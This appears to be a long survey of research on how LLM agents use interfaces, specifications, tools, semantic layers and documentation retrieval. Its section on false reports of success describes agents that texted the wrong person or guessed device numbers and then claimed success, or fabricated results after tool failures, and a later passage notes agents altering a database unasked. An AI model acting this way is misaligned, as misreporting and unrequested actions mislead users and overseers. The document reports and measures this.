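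GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 first wrote the whole page as code, for 150 questions each. Depending on the model, 17% to 45% of the attempts produced no working page. Of the working pages, 36% to 82% misrepresented at least one part of the question. In one case, GPT-5's page showed a sales target of $950,000 as out of reach, with a maximum of about $933,000. The code tested too coarse a grid of possible increases and trained its prediction model on the wrong part of the data. A page built from a correct specification reached $1.25 million.

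The alternative was a short JSON specification with named properties for the outcome, the subset of data, the objective, the constraints and so on. Ordinary software then built the page from it. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 1,215 specifications, and 52.4% were correct. The other 578 failed in two ways:

- 58 did not compile, so software could detect the error
- 520 compiled but did not match the question

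The automatic check therefore caught only one wrong specification in ten. It missed, for example, a request for the most important factors that set the number of factors to −5, which returned the least important ones. The LAMMPS checking tool similarly passed a script with an oversized box.

Gathani and colleagues argue that the specification still helps because a person can compare a few named properties with the question. Language models were poor at this. They agreed with human reviewers only 64% of the time on whether a specification contained any error, and were worse at identifying the kind of error. People therefore named the error, and the model received a description of it, an instruction for fixing it and some worked examples. This reduced wrong specifications from 578 to 238, leaving 80.4% of all specifications correct.

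The repairs also introduced new mistakes. In some cases, the model fixed one property but broke a neighbouring one, for example by replacing a filter with a restriction on the whole analysis.

The 80.4% figure is optimistic for everyday use because the reviewers could see the correct interpretation of every question. The researchers also didn't try the same guided repair on the directly written code, so they couldn't compare how easy the two are to fix. Specifications are probably easier, since a reviewer can read a dozen properties much faster than a program.

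### Plain-language and formal plans

A formal notation can also change what a model writes before any software checks it. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) compares plans in ordinary words with plans in PDDL, a formal language that describes actions by what must be true before and after them. A PDDL plan for finding the cheapest red T-shirt might contain the step `(filter_by_price "low")`. The tasks came from a benchmark of 104 tasks on live websites, with human plans for comparison.

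GPT-5 nano, a small model from 2025, wrote shorter plans in PDDL than in plain language, averaging 4.4 steps instead of 5.5. The human plans averaged 3.0. In PDDL, 15.4% of the model's steps had no counterpart in the human plan, compared with 29.4% in plain language. The share of human steps with an exact match rose from 60.6% in plain language to 67.7% in PDDL. It also rose for Claude Haiku 4.5 (from 54.9% to 66.7%) and slightly for Gemini 2.5 Flash (from 61.4% to 64.3%).

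This is evidence against the idea that natural language is always easier for a model to use. However, the improvement is in the plans, as scored by GPT-5 nano. The plans were also not the main obstacle, since even with human plans GPT-5 nano completed only 36.4% of the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 17.3%.

The agents mostly failed at clicking, typing and keeping track of the page. When GPT-5 nano had to write out each action in full, 34% of its actions were invalid, compared with 2% when it picked from a numbered list of valid actions. But Aghzal and colleagues found that the model then often chose arbitrarily when it was unsure. As in the schema experiment, preventing invalid output did not make the model better at deciding what to do. The researchers suggest letting an agent signal uncertainty instead of making it choose an action at every step.

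Feedback from the website also had a limited effect. About a third of GPT-5 nano's actions changed nothing on the page, and in 10.4% of failures it repeated the same action more than three times. The agents did better after one round of replanning, when they could use what they had learned about the site.

### Finding another route after a failure

An agent can understand an error message and still be unable to act on it. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 830 questions, each with at least two solutions, that an agent could answer by searching a library of 4,450 functions. In one condition, the software disabled the first suitable function the agent tried and returned an explicit message that the function was unavailable and the agent should try another.

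| Model | Normal accuracy | Accuracy with a function disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% |

Larger models scored higher overall but were no better at coping with the loss of a function. Much of the difficulty was in finding a replacement. In more than half of each model's failures, the right function never appeared in its search results. When the prompt contained only the three functions relevant to the question, Qwen2.5 lost little accuracy. An error message that names a suitable alternative might therefore help much more than one that only prompts the agent to search.

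These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and Wang and colleagues did not systematically test models that reason before they answer. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (November 2026) still found that agents recovered correctly from tool failures in only 19% to 68% of cases. Kraishan found that after a fault, agents went back to the same tool at least three times in a row in up to 22.2% of trials, but rarely repeated the exact call.

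### False reports of success

*Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026) found that agents that can't complete a task sometimes do something else and present it as success. In one test, a user asked the agent to text the last person who had messaged them. The tool for reading messages returned an error, with a hint that only recent messages were available. The agent could have asked for fewer messages. Instead, it looked up the user's contacts, texted the first person on the list and reported that the message had arrived.

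In another test, a database failure made the list of the user's devices unavailable. The agent guessed device numbers one after another, which on a real system could have started a film on a stranger's television.

The study used a language model to score how well seven models from 2024 and 2025 handled errors, on a scale from 1 to 5. The models averaged 3.72 when the system had failed completely and they only had to report it, but 2.77 when the error contained a hint at a workaround. Reasoning helped somewhat. When weather data for Paris was missing but other regions were available, one version of Qwen3 gave up, while the reasoning version tried Lyon or Marseille.

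*Beyond Perfect APIs* describes these false reports as occasional and doesn't count them. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) counts them by comparing agents' claims with the state of the database afterwards. Among agents that explicitly declare when they have finished, 75.8% of failures on a set of tasks with everyday apps came with a claim of success. The rate ranged from 13% to 89% across models. Agents often read some data, changed nothing and announced that the job was done. Language models that judged the transcripts tended to believe these claims, so checking the database is much safer than having another model judge the transcript.

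Explicit errors considerably reduce false reports. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, 6% to 26% of runs with a fault ended with the agent confidently stating a result it had never obtained. When a tool refused outright, the agent usually reported the failure honestly. Agents invented results far more often when a tool returned only part of the data, in up to 38% of runs.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (September 2026) similarly found that the rate of fabrication depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response marked the failure explicitly. Agents made up a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. Adding one prompt sentence that named a failure state cut dishonest answers to about a tenth. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also found fewer unsupported claims on 100 tasks when a policy tied what the agent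 could report to its evidence.

These findings support a strict format for what a tool returns as well as for what an agent sends. If the refund database times out halfway through reading last week's records, `refund_count` could return the partial count of 14 or an error marked as incomplete data. If it returns only the number, the agent can't tell that days are missing. *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) makes the general point that if two situations require different actions but look the same through the interface, better reasoning can't guarantee that the agent chooses correctly.

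## Do higher-level functions prevent the errors of low-level programs?

An error message comes only after the model has made a mistake, and many wrong values never produce one. A high-level function can prevent mistakes by leaving the model fewer decisions. The person who writes `refund_count` works out the tables, units and filters once, and can test the function before any agent uses it. The agent then has to decide only which city, amount and dates the manager means.

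However, a function handles only the questions its author anticipated. For example, an agent that writes its own SQL can try to count refunds on gift cards, which `refund_count` can't do.

### What happens to each kind of error

A high-level function eliminates some of the errors found in low-level programs and moves others elsewhere:

| Error in a low-level program | With a high-level function |
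|---|---|
| Malformed syntax | Only the short call can be malformed, and software can enforce its format |
| Invented name | The model writes no table or column names, and a schema check rejects an invented function |
| Wrong type | A schema check rejects it |
| Wrong order | Impossible inside the function, still possible between calls |
| Unstated default | The function's author chooses it for every caller |
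| Wrong value | Fewer values to get wrong, but the model can still misread the request |
| Wrong strategy | Becomes the choice of the wrong function |

A model that calls `refund_count` can no longer confuse cents with euros, for example, but it can still use the wrong dates for "last week".

Functions also bring errors of their own:

- No function fits the request.
- A function almost fits, and the agent calls it anyway. If the manager asks for refunds excluding gift cards, the agent might call `refund_count`, which has no argument for the product, and report a number that includes them.
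- The function is wrong. If its author forgot to exclude pending refunds, every caller gets an inflated count. One correction fixes all later calls, but until then the answers are consistent and so look trustworthy.

### An early language designed for models

Microsoft researchers built an interface around the mistakes models make as early as 2023. Gandhi, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Natural Language Commanding via Program Synthesis*, describe the Office Domain Specific Language (ODSL), in which a model writes short programs to edit PowerPoint presentations. This one makes every title bold and teal:

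```
titles = select_text(scope="Presentation", name="Title")
format_text(textRanges=titles, bold=true, color="teal")
```

Software then translates the program into calls to PowerPoint's own programming interface. The model still has to follow a strict syntax, but it can do a lot with each statement. The language has four main kinds of statement (select, insert, format and delete), which follow the same pattern for slides, shapes and text. It avoids offering several ways to do the same thing, and it leaves out operations that a user couldn't undo, such as closing a file.

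A small language also makes it practical to correct some mistakes automatically. If the model writes `insert_picture`, the software changes it to `insert_images`. If the model's program includes a circle, which the language doesn't have, the software inserts an ellipse with equal height and width. In a test of 197 requests with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, 191 programs were acceptable with automatic correction and 181 without it.

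Automatic correction can also hide a mistake. Transparency in ODSL runs from 0 to 1, and the software lowers any higher number to 1. That works if the model writes 100 to mean fully transparent. But if it wrote 50 to mean half transparent, the shape would become invisible, and an interface error would turn into a semantic one.

Gandhi and colleagues write that models do worse with Office's ordinary programming libraries, but they didn't measure this. They also tested only requests that ODSL could express, leaving out charts and comments, for example. The result therefore measures how well the model used ODSL when ODSL was sufficient, but not how often it would be sufficient.

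### The coverage calculation

How often an agent succeeds depends on both of these things, and on what it does with the other requests:

overall success = *c* × *s* + (1 − *c*) × *f*

Here *c* is the share of requests that the functions cover, *s* is the agent's success rate on those requests, and *f* is the success rate of its fallback on the rest.

Suppose the higher-level functions cover 80% of requests and the agent gets 95% of those right. With no fallback, its overall success rate is 0.8 × 0.95 = 76%, which is worse than a low-level agent that succeeds 80% of the time. If the agent with functions can also write SQL for the remaining requests and gets 60% of them right, its overall rate rises to 88%. It would need to get 20% of them right to match the low-level agent.

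The success rate counts both declined requests and wrong answers as failures. If the agent without a fallback recognises every request it can't handle, it declines 20% of requests and answers 4% wrongly, so 95% of the answers the manager receives from it are right. A low-level agent with an 80% success rate may answer the other 20% wrongly, in which case only 80% of its answers are right. For some purposes, then, the agent with the lower success rate is the better choice.

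How much a fallback helps depends on whether the agent uses it for requests that no function covers. If the agent forces half of those requests into a function that almost fits and sends the rest to the fallback, overall success falls from 88% to 82%. The additional failures are wrong numbers that look plausible.

Builders can raise *c* by adding functions, but somebody has to write and maintain each one. A longer list of similar functions may also make it harder to choose the right one, which would lower *s*.

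### Two kinds of semantic layer

The best evidence on high-level functions comes from text-to-SQL, the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a database query. Large company databases make this hard. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) reports that an agent built on OpenAI's o1-preview solved 91.2% of the tasks in Spider, an established benchmark, but only 17.0% of those in Spider 2.0, where databases often have more than a thousand columns.

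Many companies now add a semantic layer, a curated set of definitions of business measures such as revenue or refunds. The term covers two quite different designs. In one, the definitions are text for the model to read, and the model still writes the SQL:

```
amount_cents is in cents. Count a refund only if its status is 'issued'.
A refund belongs to the city of the shop that took the order.
```

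In the other, the definitions are code. The model names a measure and some filters, and an ordinary program called an engine writes the SQL:

```json
{"metric": "refund_count",
 "filters": {"city": "Berlin", "min_amount": 100,
             "week_starting": "2026-11-23"}}
```

Only the engine-based design is a high-level function. Better results with the written definitions show that models lack knowledge about the database, not that higher-level functions prevent errors.

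### Written definitions

Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026) tested the written kind in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*. Both work at Cube, a company that makes semantic layers. They gave three models 100 questions about a retail database with 25 tables, and excluded one question because its reference query was too heavy to run. Each model answered every question twice, once with only the database schema and once with an added document of about 9,000 characters. The models had one attempt each time, without tools or error messages.

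| Model | Schema only | With definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% |

The definitions mostly fixed errors that no syntax check could find. For example, the inventory table records each product's stock once a day. Without the document, models often added up all the days and overstated the stock roughly a thousandfold. They also took "last quarter" to mean the quarter before today's date, but the data ends in 2009, so they got an empty result.

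The document also led each model to miss some questions it had answered correctly without it. Opus gained 22 correct answers and lost 5, Sonnet gained 30 and lost 8, and GPT-5.4 gained 27 and lost 4.

About 30% of answers were still wrong. Many of these questions needed percentiles, correlations or complex multi-step queries, which the models rarely wrote correctly even with the document. Rumiantsau and Fokeev suggest defining such calculations in advance as named measures. That would be a step towards high-level functions, but they did not test an engine.

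### An engine that writes the SQL

dbt Labs, which also sells a semantic layer, tested its own engine-based design. Ganz and Perigaud (2026), in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, used 11 questions about an insurance database and ran each one 20 times. Three of the questions needed chains of joins that were too long for the engine. dbt then had a language model add three tables that joined some of the existing ones, along with matching definitions, and repeated the test.

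| Questions | Sonnet 4.6, own SQL | Sonnet 4.6, engine | GPT-5.3 Codex, own SQL | GPT-5.3 Codex, engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 covered by the engine | 62.5% | 100% | 51.2% | 100% |
| 3 not covered | 70.0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| All 11 | 64.5% | 72.7% | 64.5% | 72.7% |
| All 11, with three added tables | 90.0% | 98.2% | 84.1% | 100% |

Before dbt added the tables, the engine covered 73% of the questions and answered all of those correctly, so its overall score was also 73%. If the agent had written SQL for the other three questions, the overall score would have been 92% with Sonnet and 100% with Codex, according to the formula. This assumes the agent would always have known when to switch to SQL, which is plausible here because the engine returns an error for a query it can't build.

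Even without the engine, the added tables raised Sonnet's accuracy with its own SQL by about 25 points and Codex's by about 20. With the same tables available, the engine's remaining advantage was 8 points for Sonnet and 16 for Codex. An agent that writes SQL over a better-organised database may therefore get much of the apparent benefit of high-level functions.

Rumiantsau and Fokeev argue that an engine could provide at least the gains they got from written definitions, because it would force the model to apply them. The zeros in dbt's results are a good reason to doubt this, since an engine can rule out questions that a model given only a document could still attempt.

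Ganz and Perigaud also claim that the engine "never silently returns wrong data". The engine guarantees that joins and sums follow the definitions, but the model can still pick the wrong measure, and the engine would then return a valid number for that measure. In a wider comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 got about 87% of the covered questions right with the engine, less than the smaller Sonnet 4.6. dbt doesn't report how many of Opus's failures were error messages rather than wrong data.

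Eleven questions are too few to support firm conclusions. Sonnet would score its 62.5% with its own SQL if it always got the same five of the eight questions right. *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt’s Semantic Layer Benchmark* (Muller-Molina, 2026) reports 220 correct answers in 220 runs for a rival company's product, which doesn't need a hand-built layer. When several products score close to 100%, the benchmark can't show which is best.

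### Separating definitions from ready-made queries

*Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (Ye, 2026) tests this in more detail on DABStep, a benchmark of questions about card payments and the fees that merchants pay on them. By an unusual convention in the database, an empty field in a fee rule means that the rule applies to every value of that field. In one task, the agent had to find the average fee for a credit transaction of 50 euros. SQL that followed the convention returned 0.352294. SQL that ignored it also ran, but returned 0.353053.

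Four models wrote their own SQL under each of four conditions. The definitions came only from the benchmark's documentation, and Ye finalized them before the first run. The table gives accuracy on the hard questions, most of which concern fees.

| Condition | GLM-5.3 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema only | 13.9% | 22.6% | 22.9% | 37.0% |
| Lookup tools with empty definitions | 19.3% | 22.6% | 38.0% | 51.2% |
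| Manual pasted into the prompt | 22.9% | 42.9% | 23.8% | 50.3% |
| Lookup tools with definitions | 55.1% | 56.6% | 68.4% | 77.4% |

Adding the tools without any content raised accuracy by 0 to 15 points. Filling in the definitions raised it by another 26 to 36 points. The content therefore mattered more than the tools, although the weak results from the pasted manual suggest that an agent must also be able to find the right passage when it needs it.

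Ye then turned the definitions into two database views, which are stored queries that other queries can use like tables. With the right values filled in, the views gave the correct answer to all 176 hard questions they covered. On the same questions, models writing their own SQL from the definitions scored 60.8%, 62.7%, 73.9% and 94.9%, in the order of the table. The views were thus much more accurate than the weaker models' SQL and slightly more accurate than GPT-5.6's.

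The views covered only about 53% of the hard questions, so coverage decides how useful they are. Putting Ye's results into the formula gives these estimates:

| Model | SQL with definitions | Views only | Views, with SQL as the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 55% | 53% | 76% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 57% | 52% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 53% | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 | 77% | 53% | 80% |

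Used alone, the views do worse than any of the models. With a fallback, they would add about 20 points for the two weaker models, 14 for Sonnet 5 and 3 for GPT-5.6. These estimates are optimistic because Ye's software, rather than a model, recognised the covered questions by their wording, chose the view and filled in the merchant, date and other values. An agent would sometimes get those values wrong, and a few such mistakes would cancel the gain for GPT-5.6.

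Ye concludes that builders should write down the definitions first and add ready-made queries only for measures that the agent demonstrably gets wrong. The results support this for strong models, but Ye ran the full experiment only once per model. A near-repeat with GLM changed the verdict on 23% of tasks, though overall accuracy stayed similar. The benchmark's 450 questions also follow only 113 distinct patterns, and five of those account for everything the views covered. A company whose staff ask more varied questions would get less coverage from the same work.

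Some failures needed a function to fix them, even with the definitions. GLM often looked up the rule about empty fields and then applied it wrongly. Ye found that a five-line function containing the rule answered two of the affected questions exactly.

A function that only reads data also prevents accidental damage. In the two conditions with an unrestricted SQL tool, the models submitted 166 statements that would have changed the database, usually to store intermediate results, and two agents did change it. Agents with the lookup tools submitted none. Their prompts listed the forbidden operations, and the check that would have blocked those operations was never triggered.

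### Using an engine for part of the query

An agent can combine the engine's query with its own. In *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (Kim, Khoeurn and Yoon, 2026), the model first sends short requests to an engine, which returns SQL with the right tables, columns and joins. The model then copies these parts into a longer query, where it can add features the engine lacks, such as nested queries. The agent therefore doesn't necessarily fail when the engine can't produce the whole query.

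With Gemini 3 Pro, the system answered 515 of 547 questions correctly (94%) on a version of Spider 2.0. Agents that worked from the raw schema had scored between 2% and 31%, but they used older models and had no access to the curated definitions. Kim and colleagues, two of whom work for the company that built the system, didn't test Gemini without the semantic layer, so the layer's contribution is unknown.

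They also warn that people who improve a semantic layer after seeing the test questions may write the answers into it. The benchmark score then overstates both *c* and *s* for new questions. Some of the remaining failures were coverage problems too, such as a missing join or a column with no description.

### Named tools for scientific images

The same argument has come up in scientific visualisation, where agents use ParaView, a program that turns simulation data into three-dimensional images. In *Domain-Grounded Tool Orchestration for LLM-Guided Scientific Analysis*, Lee, Jourdain and colleagues (2026) argue that agents should call named tools such as `show_streamlines` instead of writing Python scripts. All of the researchers work at Kitware, the company that develops ParaView.

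They consider four kinds of error in generated scripts:

- Invented functions disappear, because the agent chooses from a fixed list.
- Missing components disappear, because each tool already contains what it needs.
- Missing settings become less of a problem, because the tools have defaults.
- Wrong strategies remain possible. An ontology, here a short file that links physical phenomena to suitable tools, is supposed to make them rarer.

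This argument is based on reasoning about the design. The study never runs scripts and tools on the same tasks, yet its conclusion contrasts correct analyses from the tools with silent failures from scripts. The argument also assumes that a script runs once and returns only an image, but an agent can just as well run a script, read the numbers it prints and write a better one. The agent may also already know the libraries the script uses.

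The tools also had problems in a trial where the researchers asked a model with 38 tools to find certain points in a pressure field and draw streamlines from them. The model chose the right tools in the right order, but it named the field `Pressure` instead of `p`, its name in the data, and the first call returned nothing. The streamline tool needed a repair because ParaView 6.1 had changed the underlying function. An advantage of tools is that one person can fix them for every agent, but the repair shows that "tested code" needs continued testing.

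In another trial, a tool worked correctly but gave a misleading result. It measured the layer of slow air next to a wing and returned a shape factor of about 2. The shape factor normally helps distinguish smooth from turbulent flow, but the simulation's grid had only three or four cells across that layer, too few for the number to be reliable. Only a further check established that the flow was turbulent.

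Direct comparisons of scripts and tools in ParaView are rare. *An Evaluation-Centric Paradigm for Scientific Visualization Agents* (2025) compared them on one task, making an image of a bonsai tree. The script-writing agent typically finished sooner than the agent with named tools, but it used more tokens and produced a worse image. It couldn't look at its own images, which may explain the difference in quality. Named tools don't guarantee good results, though. In *SciVisAgentBench* (2026), an agent with the same tools scored only 24.6 with GPT-5.2 and 26.4 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a suite of ParaView tasks.

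The Kitware study tested the effect of the ontology in one controlled experiment. GPT-4o-mini chose tools equally well with and without it, probably because the tool descriptions already contained enough information. At least for the questions tested, this result undercuts the paper's claim that models without the ontology often choose poor approaches.

On 34 multiple-choice questions about interpreting results, the model's accuracy rose from 41% to 91% when the prompt included the relevant fact from the ontology, but only to 56% when it included the whole ontology. The 91% partly reflects reading comprehension, since the fact often came close to stating the answer. Still, the model did misread results without the fact, and tended to call the flow turbulent even when the shape factor indicated smooth flow or air that had separated from the wing.

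A high-level function can therefore return a correct result that the agent misunderstands. The same can happen on a smaller scale with `refund_count`. If it returns 14 and two of those refunds belong to one order, an agent that doesn't know what the function counts could tell the manager that 14 customers got their money back.

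## How much documentation does an agent need, and can it be retrieved?

An agent may report 14 refunds as 14 customers, or misread amounts stored in cents, because it lacks a sentence of documentation. A model can get this information from its training or from text in its context. How much text it needs depends mostly on how familiar it is with the language or the functions.

Models are trained on so much SQL and Python that a company only has to document what is specific to its own systems, such as its tables. For an unfamiliar language, the documentation has to cover the grammar, function names, and parameters, and include complete example programs.

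Chargeishvili (2026), in *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning*, measured how much documentation helps models write FORM, a language that particle physicists use to manipulate very long algebraic expressions. Models have seen little FORM in training, and habits from other languages often mislead them. For example, FORM has no built-in function for derivatives. On a set of 100 tasks, none of the models tested without documentation wrote a program that ran. With the first 6,000 characters of a syntax guide (probably 1,500 to 2,000 tokens) in the prompt, the best large model, GLM-5.3, wrote 65 programs that ran.

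The guide helped less on tasks that depended less on FORM's own idioms. On 22 self-contained tasks, three large models each solved 7 to 9 without documentation and 11 to 13 with it.

A short guide seems to teach a model to write valid programs more than correct ones. GLM-5.3 wrote programs that ran for 24 of 44 tasks from a FORM tutorial, but solved only 8 of the 41 tasks whose answers software could check.

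### Loading, searching and training

The simplest way to supply documentation is to put all of it in the context. This leaves nothing out, but the text uses tokens in every call to the model, and a large collection won't fit.

Retrieval searches a store of documentation and puts only the best matches in the context. The search usually starts from the user's request. Some methods count the words the request shares with each page. Others use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. An embedding search may connect "customers who got their money back" to `refund_count` though they share no words.

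Training the model on the language avoids the search, because the knowledge becomes part of the model. But someone has to collect the examples and retrain the model when the functions change. Chargeishvili trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on 4,633 examples, which took about 35 minutes on one graphics processor. Without any documentation, the trained model got 83 of the 100 programs to run. With the guide, GLM-5.3 got 65 to run and the untrained Qwen3-8B got 34.

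The comparison probably overstates the trained model's ability, because a similar process generated its training examples and the reference answers for those 100 tasks. The trained model solved 6 of the 41 tutorial tasks, two fewer than GLM-5.3. *Programming by Backprop* (2025) explores a variant that trains a model on the written rules, so that the prompt only has to refer to them.

### When a page is missing

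A search has to find every page that the task needs. If it finds each one with probability *r*, independently of the others, and the task needs *k* pages, it finds them all with probability *r*ᵏ:

| Pages needed | *r* = 0.90 | *r* = 0.95 | *r* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 3 | 73% | 86% | 97% |
| 6 | 53% | 74% | 94% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% |

When a function's documentation page is missing from the context, the model tends to invent the function's name. Nothing marks the page as missing, so the model writes the name that seems most likely. In a workflow language that Microsoft uses, the function for sending an email is `SendEmailV2`, while the one for looking up the user's profile is `MyProfile_V2`. A model that had seen only the second name might reasonably assume that the first also has an underscore and wrongly write `SendEmail_V2`.

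Even if software rejects the invented name, the agent may then settle for a tool that almost fits.

A second search can help, but only if the agent detects that something is missing. If two searches were independent and each found a page 90% of the time, at least one would find it 99% of the time. But a second search with similar words will probably miss the same page again. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) proposes that models explore an unfamiliar language's documentation for themselves and check their solutions as they go.

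### The Microsoft workflow studies

Two 2024 studies compared retrieval with training on Microsoft's workflow language. Its programs automate office tasks, such as posting a message to a team whenever someone fills in a form. The syntax borrows from JavaScript, which models write well, so the hard part is getting the names right.

The first study, *A Comparative Study of DSL Code Generation* (Bassamzadeh and Methani, 2024), compared two ways of generating workflows that draw on about 700 public APIs (interfaces through which programs use a service). One used OpenAI's Codex model, trained on 67,000 pairs of a request and a workflow. The other used GPT-4 without that training. For each request, software searched pairs of the same kind for up to 20 similar examples and added them to GPT-4's prompt, along with definitions of relevant functions.

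The GPT-4 and Codex systems chose equally accurate sequences of functions on 1,000 test requests. With the fullest documentation, GPT-4's programs failed to parse 2.7 percentage points less often than Codex's, but they contained invented function names 0.9 points more often and invented parameters 2.0 points more often. The study doesn't report the underlying rates, so it is hard to judge how much these differences matter. It also compared two different models, so retrieval may not fully explain the differences.

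Raising the number of examples from 5 to 20, without definitions, reduced parse failures by about 3 points, invented names by 7 and invented parameters by 15. Adding definitions to the five examples instead reduced invented parameters by about 20 points but slightly increased parse failures. Examples seem to teach syntax better, while definitions list the exact parameters.

Bassamzadeh and Methani also concluded that too many function descriptions can confuse a model. Their evidence is that invented parameters rose by almost 6 points when the prompt defined functions that resembled the request instead of the functions in the examples. But that comparison replaced one set of definitions with another. Including both sets raised invented parameters by only about 1 point over the better set alone, so the choice of definitions seems to have mattered more than how many there were.

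In the second study, reported in *Plan with Code*, Bassamzadeh and Methani (2024) removed ten APIs from the training data so that the trained model had never seen them, then tested both systems on 136 workflows that used them. The system with retrieval scored 7 points higher on similarity to the correct workflow and invented slightly fewer function names.

That result is less favourable to retrieval than it looks, because the similarity score compares only the sequence of function names. GPT-4's programs failed to parse 12 points more often than the trained model's and contained invented parameters 13 points more often. No examples of the new APIs were available to retrieve, so the prompt contained definitions of the right functions but examples of other ones. A company that adds a new function should probably add a few examples of its use as well as a description.

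### A small trained model in production

By 2026, Microsoft had a production system based on GPT-4 with retrieval. In *SLM Finetuning for Natural Language to Domain Specific Code Generation in Production*, Nair, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2026) tried to replace it with a much smaller model. They trained several models on about 68,000 pairs, and the best was Mistral 7B, trained with a few retrieved examples in its prompts.

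| System | Similarity to the correct workflow | Programs that failed to parse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with 5 retrieved examples | 0.70 | 2.1% |
| Codex, trained without examples in its prompts | 0.70 | 3.8% |
| Mistral 7B, trained without examples in its prompts | 0.72 | 3.9% |
| Mistral 7B, trained and used with 3 examples | 0.72 | 1.8% |
| Mistral 7B, trained with 3 examples and used with none | 0.71 | 1.4% |

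In the earlier studies, the trained model's main weakness on familiar APIs was syntax. Training with examples in the prompt seems to have removed that weakness, even when the examples were later left out. The Mistral rows with examples differ only slightly (four programs in 1,000), and in a later deployment test 2.2% of the output from each of GPT-4 and Mistral failed to parse. The clearest gain was speed, with a median response time of 1.3 seconds for Mistral and 13 seconds for GPT-4, partly because Mistral is much smaller.

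The study also shows how much work it can take to change which service the model uses. One customer wanted its own service used where several similar ones were available. On 12 test workflows for this service, the trained model scored 0.06 for similarity. Adding 12 examples to the training data raised the score only to 0.07. The researchers then rephrased the requests to make 64 examples and added explanations and function lists, which raised it to 0.53. Tagging the customer's requests raised it to 0.65.

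The initial 0.06 doesn't necessarily mean that the model didn't know the service, because it may have chosen a competitor's functions instead. Nair and colleagues didn't test GPT-4 with retrieval on the same workflows, so the experiment can't show which method adapts better. They warn that trained models quickly become outdated when the functions change, and they still prefer retrieval or larger models for fields that change fast.

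### Searching tens of thousands of tools

In *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a much larger retrieval test, ToolRet, from more than 30 existing datasets. It has 7,615 requests and 43,215 tools. The tool descriptions average 175 tokens, so together they would take about 7.5 million tokens.

The best embedding model returned every tool labelled as necessary in its first ten results for only 32% of requests. Reordering the results with a second model raised this to at most 34%. The best embedding model scored 33.8 on nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 100 and also rewards ranking the right tools near the top. Some models that do well at searching ordinary documents did worse than simple word matching. Shi and colleagues suggest that requests share few words with the descriptions of the tools they need, so a search model has to infer the user's goal.

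The poor search results also hurt the agents' performance. On one group of tasks, GPT-3.5 succeeded 62.0% of the time with tools people selected in advance and 50.6% of the time with tools found by search. Training the search models on over 200,000 examples raised the agents' success rates by 10 to 20%.

ToolRet somewhat understates how well search works, because a large collection often contains several tools that do the same job. For example, one request asks for historical events on a particular date. Only one tool is labelled correct in the original benchmark, but at least four others would also work, and a search that finds one of those others gets no credit. In *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used language models to look for such equivalents in a version of the benchmark with fuller tool descriptions, and found at least one for 67.9% of the sub-tasks.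 Counting these as correct raised the nDCG scores of eight search models by 5 to 7 points on average.

The correction also reduced the apparent benefit of training search models on tool data by 30% to 47%, because some of the training had only taught them which of several equivalent tools the benchmark counted as correct. Even after the correction, the best model found a complete set of tools for only 42% of requests that needed web services.

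### Testing the arithmetic

Zhang (2026), in *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents*, grouped ToolRet's requests by the number of tools they need. Each search covered only the tools from the request's original dataset, which is much easier than searching all of them. These are the results for one ordinary embedding model, with the last column added from the formula:

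| Tools needed | Average share of needed tools found | Requests with every tool found | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 61% | 43% | 37% |
| 3 | 47% | 17% | 10% |
| 4 or more | 46% | 13% | 4% or less |

When the formula uses the share measured for each group, it underestimates how often a search finds every needed tool. Successes cluster, as errors do in low-level programs, so a search that finds one of the needed tools is more likely to find the others. But *r* falls as *k* rises, so someone who measured *r* on requests for a single tool would predict complete results for 30% of requests that need three tools, almost twice the true figure.

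Zhang also tested 345 requests in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps with 456 functions. The median request needs six functions. Many are prerequisites that the user would never mention, such as logging in to an app before sending a message from it. The same embedding model found all the needed functions within its first 16 results for 2% of requests. When a language model first split each request into parts, the share of needed functions found rose from 19% to 42%, but the share of requests for which all of them were found rose only to 3.5%.

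Two methods did much better. One, a search model trained on 90 labelled requests for the same apps, found a complete set 33% of the time. The other, a language model that browsed the apps step by step, found one 30% of the time and typically needed 31 model calls and about five minutes per request. When it failed, it had usually found the function the request was about but not the functions that supplied its inputs.

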